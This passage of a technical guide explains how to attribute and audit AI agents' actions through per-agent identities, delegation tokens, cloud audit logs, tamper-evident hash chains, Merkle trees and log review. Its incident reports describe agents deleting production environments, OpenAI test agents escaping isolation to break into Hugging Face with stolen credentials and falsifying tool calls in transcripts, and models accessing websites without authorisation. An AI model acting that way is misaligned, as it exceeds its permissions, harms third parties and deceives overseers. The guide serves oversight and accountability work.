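The first remedy is to give each agent its own principal, such as a service account in Kubernetes or a role on AWS. Sub-agents need their own too, or the log won't distinguish them from the agent that started them. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) treat an agent as a type of workload, meaning a running program with its own identity. They also want that identity labeled as AI-driven software, so that a service can distinguish an agent from a person or an ordinary program.

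With separate identities, the final entry shows `db-agent` but no longer shows who asked. This matters most when the agent has more authority than the people who use it. A junior employee who isn't allowed to delete databases could ask `ops-agent` to do it, and the log would show an agent taking an action it was allowed to take. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

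The next step is to give each task its own short-lived credential. A service outside the agent issues the credential when the task starts and attaches the task's identifier to it. In the example record, that identifier was the session name `act-7f3c`. An auditor who finds this name in the provider's log can use it to look up the user, the ticket and the approval in the gateway's records, as long as those records still exist. The name can also be misleading, because on AWS the caller that assumes a role supplies the session name. The issuing service should therefore choose the name and prevent the agent from assuming the role on its own.

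Expiry also helps with attribution, because a thief can use a copied credential to leave entries in the agent's name only until it expires. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials for this kind of machine identity after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Kuehlewind and Birkholz go further and rule out bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. In their design, the credential works only with a key that the agent's software generates and keeps, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

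### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth is a family of standards that let a person or company give software limited access to a service. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), sets out how a program can trade one token for another. It defines delegation tokens, which name both the user and the program acting for them, and impersonation tokens, which name only the user.

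In the example, delegation would take these steps:

1. Staff member 4471 signs in, and `ops-agent` receives a token with `staff:4471` as its subject.
2. `ops-agent` sends this token to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, together with a token that proves its own identity.
3. The server checks whether `ops-agent` may act for this user. The user's token can include a `may_act` claim that lists who may. The server then issues a new token with `ops-agent` in the `act` (actor) claim.
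4. `ops-agent` hands the new token to `db-agent`, which repeats the exchange with its own proof of identity.

The final token contains the whole chain:

```json
{
  "sub": "staff:4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "db-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "ops-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the previous actor. If a service logs these claims, an auditor can see the user and both agents in one entry.

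The inner part is weaker evidence than it looks. A draft on actor chains submitted to the IETF notes that earlier actors are "informational only" under RFC 8693, which does not define how to preserve and validate the path across successive exchanges. If a server dropped `ops-agent` during the second exchange, the resulting token would still be valid and would not show the omission. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), adds that existing standards do not represent actors consistently across token types or classify what kind of entity an actor is.

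A supplier can support RFC 8693 but issue only impersonation tokens. The log then does not identify the agent, as happens with a borrowed credential. A buyer should ask to see a token and the log entry it produces.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose also recording the delegation path outside the token. Whenever one party delegates authority to another, the system would record the delegator, the recipient, the scope and any constraints. Nobody along the chain could remove or reorder earlier parties. Each service would log the requests it received at its own boundary, regardless of what the agent reported. The draft is in its first version, and a team that wants such records today has to build the system itself.

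### What Kubernetes and AWS keep

Kubernetes impersonation records both the agent and the user it acts for in the audit log. `db-agent` authenticates as itself and adds a header that names staff member 4471. The API server checks that `db-agent` has permission to impersonate the staff member, then evaluates the request as if the staff member had sent it. The audit event stores the agent under `user` and the staff member under `impersonatedUser`. It omits `ops-agent` unless `db-agent` includes it in an extra field. An administrator can restrict which values the agent may put in that field, but the API server can't verify whether a permitted value is true for a particular request.

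The drawback of this record is that the request runs with the employee's permissions. An agent allowed to impersonate an administrator has the administrator's access while it does so.

On AWS, the equivalent is source identity, a short text value that a caller sets when it takes on a role. CloudTrail includes it in the log entries for that session. Nobody can change the value during the session, and it carries over if the session takes on a second role, whereas the session name can change at each step. An administrator can also require callers to set a source identity before they take on a role. But the field holds only one value, and AWS does not check that the person it identifies asked for the action, so anyone reading the log has to trust the component that set it.

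The table shows what the final entry would contain for the deletion, or for a similar deletion in Kubernetes. `db-agent` has its own identity in every row except the first.

| Arrangement | The final entry keeps | The final entry loses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's own credential | Staff member 4471 | Both agents |
| Separate identity per agent | `db-agent` | Staff member 4471 and `ops-agent` |
| Short-lived credential per task | `db-agent` and the task identifier | The user and `ops-agent`, unless the gateway's record survives |
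| Token with `act` claims | The user and both agents, if the service logs the claims | The `act` chain, if `db-agent` trades the token for a cloud role |
| Kubernetes impersonation | `db-agent` and staff member 4471 | `ops-agent` |
| AWS source identity | The role, the session name and staff member 4471 | `ops-agent` |

The loss in the `act` claims row is easy to miss. A company's tokens may contain the complete chain while CloudTrail shows only a role, because `db-agent` exchanged the token for AWS credentials just before the deletion and CloudTrail has no field for the `act` claim.

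A team on AWS can combine several of these. If `db-agent` has its own role, `act-7f3c` is the session name and `staff:4471` is the source identity, the provider's log entry records everything except `ops-agent` and the approval, and the task identifier can be used to find both. The team also has to decide which person the source identity refers to. Staff member 4471 asked for this deletion, but staff member 2096 approved it. AWS attributes its own DevOps Agent's approved actions to the approver. An auditor who doesn't know the convention could question the wrong person.

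No field in the table establishes who is responsible for the deletion. In the hierarchy that Surapani and colleagues describe, the organisation that configures an agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials has operational responsibility for it. A company can apply this by keeping a register of the team accountable for each agent identity. It should keep old versions of the register because teams change.

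### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, went down in one region in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro AI Coding Tool Was Reportedly Implicated in 13-Hour AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) says the outage lasted about 13 hours and lists the date as approximate. Nobody seriously disputes that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, was in use, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what that means.

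*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which a change would normally require. The newspaper also reported another outage involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

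Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. It denies that a second event affected AWS. It has since required peer review for production access.

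Much of both accounts can be true at once. Kiro may have chosen the deletion, and a misconfigured role may have let it through. Several records would narrow the dispute:

- Kiro's trace would show whether the tool or the engineer first proposed deleting the environment. Together with the control-plane log, it would show which of them sent the request.
- The tool's settings and approval records would show whether the engineer agreed to this particular deletion, gave a broad permission in advance, or had switched off the default request.
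- The history of the role would show who had given it the extra permissions, and when. "User error" might then refer to the engineer who ran Kiro or to whoever configured the role.
- The review system would show whether the same engineer could have made the same change by hand without a second person. If manual changes needed a reviewer and Kiro's did not, Amazon's comparison with a manual action would be much weaker.

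Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Logs of many changes could be used to test this claim, provided they separate agents' changes from engineers' own. If Kiro used the engineers' identities as well as their permissions, the caller field would not have distinguished its changes from theirs, and Amazon would have had to identify them another way.

Nobody can determine from a log whether "AI" or "access controls" caused the outage. By the Financial Times's account, it required both the tool's choice and the permission to carry it out, so removing either would have prevented it. Calling one of them the cause is a judgment about what Amazon should have foreseen and who should have prevented the outage. Amazon has the better argument when it says the access role was a fault it could fix. But that fault was in how Amazon ran its tools, and the phrase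 "user error" blames one engineer for it.

An internal review is a poor substitute for the logs, because people can revise it. Fortune (2026) describes an Amazon document about other incidents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the staff meeting to discuss the document. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an inconvenient finding, and an outsider cannot tell which without the logs.

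### Matching records across two companies

Attribution is harder when the agent belongs to another organisation. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not using them to run infrastructure. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Investigators had to trace actions back to agents, models and a company using records that nobody had designed for that purpose.

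The main attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced it on 16 July. The company could use more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the intruder had touched. It could also tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model powered it. The identities on some requests were no help, because the agents had used the credentials of Hugging Face's own users.

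OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the two companies connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nothing yet linked to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI server while investigating. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

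The match came a week after the attack ended and depended on credentials, a hostname and an account that happened to appear in both companies' records. Delegation tokens would probably not have shortened that delay. An agent using a stranger's credential does not attach an `act` claim naming itself, so these tokens identify agents only when they use the access routes their operators built for them. Faster attribution across companies depends on each company keeping its own evidence and being willing to compare it with the others'.

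At OpenAI, it was difficult to tell the agents apart because, until early July, many research workloads shared one credential for an internal package server. That credential alone could not show which agent had made a request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based instead on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

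The investigators tested whether the transcripts covered the relevant agents by drawing 100 messages at random and searching for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

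The investigators had more trouble determining which agent had made which decision. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and they passed tasks to one another. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A chain from user to agent to tool does not describe such a group. Nian and colleagues suggest that an auditor should instead reconstruct part of the network of interactions, which is much more work than following one line of delegation.

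The transcripts had defects too. They did not record when individual actions happened, so METR had to reconstruct the times. Many had small pieces missing, and METR estimates that over 7% contained tool calls the agents had deliberately falsified. These falsifications appeared to be small tests and were easy to spot. METR found no sign that transcripts had been successfully deleted afterwards, but could not rule it out. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The finding that these were OpenAI's agents is still secure, because the two companies' records independently support it, but the detailed account of what each agent did is less certain.

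### Recovering attribution from text alone

Sometimes the identity data are missing altogether, for example when an agent's output passes into a report or ticket and the receiving system strips the names and times. Nian and colleagues describe a method for this situation called implicit execution tracing. While an agent writes, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of its next tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces) in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with access to the registry of keys can later move a window along the finished text, score each stretch against the known patterns, and mark where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

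In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned tokens to the right agent with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. The segments it found overlapped with the true ones by 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. In a harder test, Nian and colleagues removed all agent identifiers and measured attribution at the level of whole agents. The method scored 21.51% to 24.45%, and the alternatives they tested scored 0% to 4.17%. The token and agent figures are different measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much removing the identifiers reduced accuracy. Even so, a method that scores below 25% is too weak to assign blame.

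The method also requires a team to add the patterns while the agents are writing and to keep the keys, and a team that can do this could write a proper log with less effort. Moreover, the method attributes text, whereas an audit of infrastructure concerns actions. If `ops-agent` and `db-agent` had written a joint report about `orders-old`, an auditor might learn which of them wrote the paragraph recommending its deletion, but not who sent the request, whose credential it carried or whether anyone had approved it. Nian and colleagues accept that the method cannot check a policy or repair an altered record, and present it as a fallback for when logs are missing.

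## How to make changes to the log detectable

The record of the `orders-old` deletion shows who asked for it, who approved it and which agent sent the request. In a dispute, people can rely on this record only if they can tell whether anyone has changed it since.

A log has integrity if nobody has edited, removed or reordered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if every relevant action has an entry, and true if the entries match what happened. A log can have integrity without being complete or true, because the software may have omitted a deletion or recorded an approval that nobody gave. Hash chains, signatures and the related mechanisms below protect integrity, but checking that a log is complete and true requires evidence from another source.

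The protection a log needs depends on who might alter it. An agent may have write access to the files that hold its own trace. An administrator of the log storage can change entries or the permissions that protect them. The organisation controls its administrators and usually its keys, and it may have a motive to alter the log when a customer or regulator asks for it. An intruder who steals an account gets that account's permissions.

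Suppose the gateway's log holds four entries about the run: the refusal, the approval, the failed request and the successful deletion. Four cases show how the mechanisms differ:

- Someone edits the approval.
- Someone removes the last entry, which records the deletion.
- Someone rewrites the whole log.
- The agent also deletes the final snapshot, and no software writes an entry for it.

### Append-only storage

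The simplest protection is a store that accepts new entries from the agent's software but doesn't let it change old ones. The store should be on another machine. Kubernetes, for example, can send audit events to an external service as well as write them to a local file. This setup prevents the agent from changing old entries, but it doesn't prevent an administrator from doing so if they can change the store's permissions.

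Write-once storage also restricts administrators. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locking stored files until a set date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file, and the AWS console includes the override in their requests by default. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete the file or shorten the lock without deleting the entire AWS account. AWS recommends compliance mode for agents' audit trails.

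The lock protects only one version of a file, so anyone with write permission can still store a newer version under the same name. An ordinary delete request also succeeds, but it only adds a marker that hides the locked version. An auditor should therefore list every version instead of opening the latest.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short digest, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing the data changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. In a hash chain, each entry stores the digest of the entry before it:

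$$d_i = H(c_i \parallel d_{i-1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $d_{i-1}$ is the previous digest, $\parallel$ means joining the two, and $d_0$ is a fixed starting value. The table uses invented, shortened digests. In this example, someone has changed the approver in entry 2 from staff member 2096 to staff member 3310.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest stored in it | Its digest before the edit | Its digest after the edit |
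|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request refused | `0000` | `3f1a` | `3f1a` |
| 2 | Approval, with the approver changed | `3f1a` | `9c07` | `e44b` |
| 3 | Provider returns an error | `9c07` | `b5e2` | `b5e2` |
| 4 | Deletion accepted | `b5e2` | `71d8` | `71d8` |

If someone edits entry 2, an auditor who recalculates its digest gets `e44b`, but entry 3 still holds the original digest, `9c07`, so the check fails there. To hide the edit, the editor would have to put `e44b` into entry 3. That changes the digest of entry 3, so entry 4 must change too, and so on to the end of the chain.

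A computer can do that in moments, and the resulting chain passes every check. Removing entry 4 is even easier, because the first three entries are already a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the final entry, because no later entry holds that entry's digest.

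An organisation can delete personal data from a chained log if the entries hold digests of the sensitive content and the content itself is kept in an encrypted store. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that clears the encrypted content when its retention period ends and leaves the chain intact. An auditor can then confirm that the entry existed but can no longer read its content.

### Signatures and where to keep the key

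A rewritten chain can pass verification because anyone can calculate a hash. If each entry also needs a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, an editor without the key cannot forge a replacement. A message authentication code (MAC) is one such value, and the auditor checks it with the same secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that verification of a chain protected this way detected all 500 attempts at tampering. However, the deletion test removed an entry from the middle. Without further protection, a chain with entries removed from the end still verifies, because the remaining codes are genuine and the links between entries are unbroken.

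An auditor who can check a MAC can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, so an outside auditor can check the log without being able to forge entries.

Neither the agent nor the log's administrators should be able to access the private key. A team can keep it in a separate signing service with its own account, or in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. The gateway sends an entry and gets a signature back. Someone who takes over the gateway could still request signatures on false entries, so the service should number what it signs and refuse to sign two entries with the same number. The organisation that owns the service can override these safeguards, so a key it controls does not protect the log from the organisation itself.

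Bellare and Yee (1997) introduced forward integrity, which limits the damage when an intruder takes over the logging machine and its key. The machine regularly calculates a new key from the current one, using a function that is impractical to reverse, and then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon gets the current key but cannot use it to forge the morning's entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries. Neither approach protects entries the machine writes after the break-in.

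### Merkle trees

Checking a chain takes time in proportion to its length. To prove that one old entry belongs to a log with a known final digest, the auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats until one digest, the root, is left. For four entries with digests $\ell_1$ to $\ell_4$, the root is

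$$r = H\big(H(\ell_1 \parallel \ell_2) \parallel H(\ell_3 \parallel \ell_4)\big)$$

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 2, it consists of $\ell_1$ and $H(\ell_3 \parallel \ell_4)$. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines the result with these two values and compares the outcome with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

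A consistency proof shows that the log still begins with the same entries it had when an earlier root was computed. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The old root $r$ should now be the hash of the left half of the new tree, so the proof is just the hash of the right half. The auditor combines it with $r$ and compares the result with the new root. If anyone had changed one of the first four entries, the two would not match.

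*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced a tree that provides short proofs of both kinds for a growing log. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that one event was present, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. Unlike Bellare and Yee, who trust the logging machine until someone breaks into it, Crosby and Wallach never trust it. They require it to keep proving to auditors that it hasn't altered the log, so tampering goes undetected if nobody asks for the proofs.

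### A digest held by someone else

All of these checks need a digest that the person altering the log cannot replace. The gateway can send its latest digest or root to an outside party such as an auditor, a customer or a timestamping service. The digest reveals almost nothing about the entries. If the outside party holds `71d8`, removing entry 4 or rewriting the chain would produce a final digest that doesn't match. Someone could still rewrite entries added since the gateway last sent a digest, which means up to ten minutes of entries if it sends one every ten minutes.

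One recipient may not be enough, because an organisation could keep two versions of its log, show one to its auditor and the other to a customer, and pass every check on both. As a defence, several independent witnesses sign each new root, and users accept only a root with those signatures. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this defence to work that followed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

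The table shows how each mechanism handles the four cases. In the first case, the editor changes entry 2 and nothing else.

| Mechanism | Approval edited | Last entry removed | Whole log rewritten | Action never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, compliance mode | Blocks it | Blocks it | Keeps the original | Not revealed |
| Hash chain | Revealed | Not revealed | Not revealed | Not revealed |
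| Signed chain | Revealed | Not revealed | Revealed, unless the writer has the key | Not revealed |
| Merkle tree, root stored with the log | Revealed | Revealed, unless someone replaces the root | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Digest or root held outside | Revealed | Revealed, if sent after that entry | Revealed, up to the last digest sent | Not revealed |
| Second source | Revealed, if it holds the same fact | Revealed, if it holds the same action | Revealed where the two differ | Revealed, if the action passed through it |

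### Why an unrecorded action needs a second source

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that integrity checks cannot establish completeness. Their proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent does only what the four entries describe. In the other, it also deletes the final snapshot, but the software does not record the deletion. The entries, their digests, their signatures and any external copies are identical in both histories. A procedure that checks only these must give the same answer both times, so it cannot correctly confirm completeness in the first history and deny it in the second.

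A hash chain can reveal changes made to records after they are written, but it can't reveal that a record was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them. The researchers detected all 28 by comparing aider's records with a ledger, kept outside aider, of its traffic with the model. In another test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

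The ledger also revealed that SWE-agent, another coding agent, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, a fault nobody had planted. When the model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so these rates may not hold for operations agents. But any agent's software could fail to record its own errors. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

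For an operations agent, the provider's control-plane log is often the best second source, though its coverage has gaps. If the provider keeps no suitable log, the service that receives the agent's calls could issue receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call and publish it, encrypted, to a log that witnesses also sign. This requires every service the agent uses to cooperate.

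A mismatch between two records can have several causes. In an invented case from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the email by another route, or a person may have used the same account. If the agent had a separate identity, the auditor could largely rule out the last explanation.

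A second source can also contain the same false data as the log. In 14 more runs, Dai and colleagues used software that changed failing test results to passing ones before the results reached the model or the record. The ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false result. But the ledger also logged the test process's exit code, which shows whether the test passed. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. For a database deletion, the equivalent is to check the database itself, as in the `state_after` field of the example record.

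### CloudTrail's digest files

AWS applies several of these mechanisms to CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, once a customer turns on validation, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers. Each hour it also delivers a digest file, which contains the hashes of that hour's log files and is signed with a private key that AWS holds. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that each digest file also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so the digest files form a chain.

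CloudTrail delivers a digest file even for an hour with no activity, so an auditor can tell a quiet hour from a missing file. If someone stops the logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest file that covers the request to stop. A file can be missing for innocent reasons, such as a wrong setting on the storage bucket, so the auditor should also check CloudTrail's delivery errors.

The protection against the customer's own staff is strong because the customer never has the key, but the customer has to run the check. CloudTrail puts the digest files in the same storage bucket as the logs, so someone who can delete the logs can often delete the digest files too. If both were deleted, the validation command would report a period that it cannot validate, but it could not restore the logs. A team should combine validation with a compliance-mode lock and run the command on a schedule. Neither step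 helps in a dispute with AWS, which controls both the log and the key.

### Agent Flight Recorder and its costs

The prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and anyone can read. The recorder groups entries into batches, usually of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then chains the batches:

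$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

where $M_t$ is the root for batch $t$. It writes only $R_t$ and a link to the previous value to the blockchain, a step known as anchoring.

| | Plain logging | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per entry | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Slowest 1% of entries | 30.7 microseconds or more | About 30 milliseconds or more |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

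The recorder described in *Agent Flight Recorder* takes about 27 microseconds longer than plain logging. The paper's abstract gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time. The slow entries are those that close a batch, when the recorder prepares and signs the blockchain transaction. Most of the measurements come from synthetic workloads, with only 38 events from real agent runs.

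Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These are estimates, because the researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. Batches of 1,000 would cut the cost on the cheaper network to $0.23, but at one entry per second they would leave about 17 minutes of entries exposed between anchors, compared with 100 seconds for batches of 100.

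With Merkle trees, the recorder detected every edit and deletion in the test, including those affecting the final entry. Only anchoring revealed a second, internally consistent version of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete log, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

### Public ledgers and independent witnesses

*Agent Flight Recorder* does not measure a blockchain against signed digest files or a timestamping service, so its results do not show that a blockchain detects more than either of them would. A witness would also have received different digests for the two versions of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes blockchain anchoring, accepts that timestamping services and transparency logs may provide similar properties under different trust assumptions.

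The main argument for a public ledger is that the parties to a dispute need not have agreed on a witness beforehand. Two companies whose agents work together may never have chosen one, and a public ledger does not depend on either company staying in business. Some agreement is still necessary, because the auditor has to know which blockchain identity belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, the organisation could anchor two versions of the log under two identities and later present whichever suited it. Someone must also have kept the entries, because nobody can recover them from a digest.

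For one company's operations agent, an independent witness is enough and is simpler to run than a public ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A public ledger is worth considering when several organisations could have a dispute and cannot agree on a witness.

### Writing the entry before the action

If the gateway acts first and writes afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves an action with no entry. A write-before-action rule reverses the order:

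1. The gateway writes an entry with the request and its decision, and waits for the log store to confirm that it has saved the entry.
2. If no confirmation arrives, the gateway refuses the request.
3. If it arrives, the gateway sends the request to the provider and records the result in another entry.

A crash can now leave an entry with no result. An auditor who finds one should check the resource, because the entry alone does not prove that the action took place. The rule covers only requests that pass through the gateway, so the log still needs a second source. The confirmation should also come from storage on another machine, since a crash could erase an entry held only in the gateway's memory.

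Kubernetes can enforce such a rule through a mode called `blocking-strict`, defined in its source code (in a copy hosted by NetApp). In this mode, a request fails if the API server cannot log its arrival. By default, the server sends audit events in batches without delaying requests. Strict mode applies to people as well as agents, so a full disk could also block an engineer's repair. A team that wants the rule only for agents can enforce it in the gateway.

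The rule is most disruptive during an outage. The fault the agent needs to repair may also have taken down the log store, and under a strict rule the agent could not even restart the store. Organisations weigh this differently. Dell's *Openshift Event Code*, guidance on an audit-log alert in a Kubernetes product, suggests that one organisation might isolate the affected machine and investigate, while another with stricter obligations would have to shut the system down.

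The gateway should refuse a deletion unless the log store has confirmed the entry, since a deletion can usually wait until the store recovers from an outage. During the outage, the gateway can still allow reads and a short list of reversible repairs, such as restarting a service, if it saves the entries on its own disk and forwards them later. Someone in control of the gateway could alter those entries before they are forwarded, so an auditor should compare them with the provider's log. The provider's log can also record urgent changes that an engineer has to make by hand.

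Failing to send a digest to the outside witness is less serious, because the entry itself is already in the log store. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue when the blockchain is unavailable, but this lengthens the period in which someone could rewrite entries undetected.

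## Reviewing the log, and the legal duty to keep it

A forbidden deletion recorded in an intact log can go unnoticed for months if nobody checks the log. Organisations use logs to raise alerts while an agent is running, to review its work routinely, and to investigate after harm occurs.

An alert has to reach someone who can stop the agent within seconds or minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cybersecurity, lists live monitoring and alerts in its advice of 24 July, together with a means of interrupting or halting an agent. An alert needs only enough detail for an operator to halt the run, which for the deletion of `orders-old` would be the operation, the database, the environment and the agent's identity. The alert should come from the gateway, because a provider's log may arrive minutes later. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds,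 so an alert would probably have come too late to prevent it, but could have prompted someone to stop the agent before it did anything else.

Routine review can wait a day or a week, and it compares many runs. A reviewer might notice that a gateway is refusing more of an agent's requests each week, or that the agent holds a permission it never uses. These comparisons require every entry, including those for successful actions, to have the same fields. Review also needs to happen while mistakes can still be undone. Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a customer who reviewed deletions weekly would find some mistakes after Railway had erased the data.

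An investigation starts from a known harm and may take weeks. It needs the most detail, including full arguments, the agent trace, the delegation chain and the earlier state of the resource. Investigators can tolerate slow searches, but they need a log that nobody has erased.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that an agent makes 100,000 tool calls in a month and 10 of them break a rule. At one minute per call, a person would need 1,667 hours to read them all, which is most of a working year. The team therefore uses a detector, a program that flags suspicious calls. The detector flags all 10 violations and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 99,990 calls. The share of its alerts that are real is

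$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1%. A reviewer would open roughly 100 false alarms for each violation.

The detector already catches every violation, so it can raise the share of its alerts that are real only by wrongly flagging fewer of the very large number of calls that comply. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of those calls, about 9% of its alerts would be real, and at 0.01% about half would be. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many false alarms to expect per 100,000 calls, because a product that is "99% accurate" may perform no better than this one.

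The detector is still useful for routine review, since it cuts the reading from 1,667 hours to about 17. It is much less suitable for waking an engineer at night, because it would raise about 34 alerts a day and only one every three days would be real. An engineer who has dismissed a hundred alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too.

### Choosing what to read

If a program can check a rule, a team can run an exact query over all 100,000 entries, for example to find completed production deletions whose `approval_id` is null. If the rule is precise and the fields are correct, every result is a violation. Where a gateway enforces the same rule, the query should return nothing, so any result indicates that the gateway failed or was bypassed. The query should also return the entries that Nian and colleagues would class as undecidable, because a missing field may hide a violation.

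Exact queries find only what someone has thought to forbid, and some rules depend on facts that another organisation holds. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed several Australian government websites in ways the company had not authorised. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a company statement saying it is unclear whether certain survey statistics from a Victorian health agency should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's access policies. OpenAI therefore could not settle the question by querying its own records alone.

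A reviewer can also start with the actions that could do the most damage or that nobody could undo, such as deleting data, widening a permission or switching off a log. If 200 of the 100,000 calls fall into these groups, one person can read them all in under four hours. This is probably the best use of a small team's time, since overlooking an unnecessary restart usually does little harm, but the company may lose its data if nobody notices a deletion.

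Someone has to rank the actions, though, and the ranking may be wrong. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and could not reverse the change. A team that ranked operations by name would probably have put an edit to a waiting list near the bottom. The ranking should depend on who is affected and whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and the agent should not produce it. The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft has an optional field for the agent's assessed risk of an action, from 0 to 1. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging volume could give its deletion a low score, and a team that sorted by this field would read that entry last.

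With random samples, nobody has to guess in advance what will go wrong, but they are poor at finding rare violations. In the hypothetical case, the chance that a sample of 1,000 calls contains at least one of the 10 violations is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

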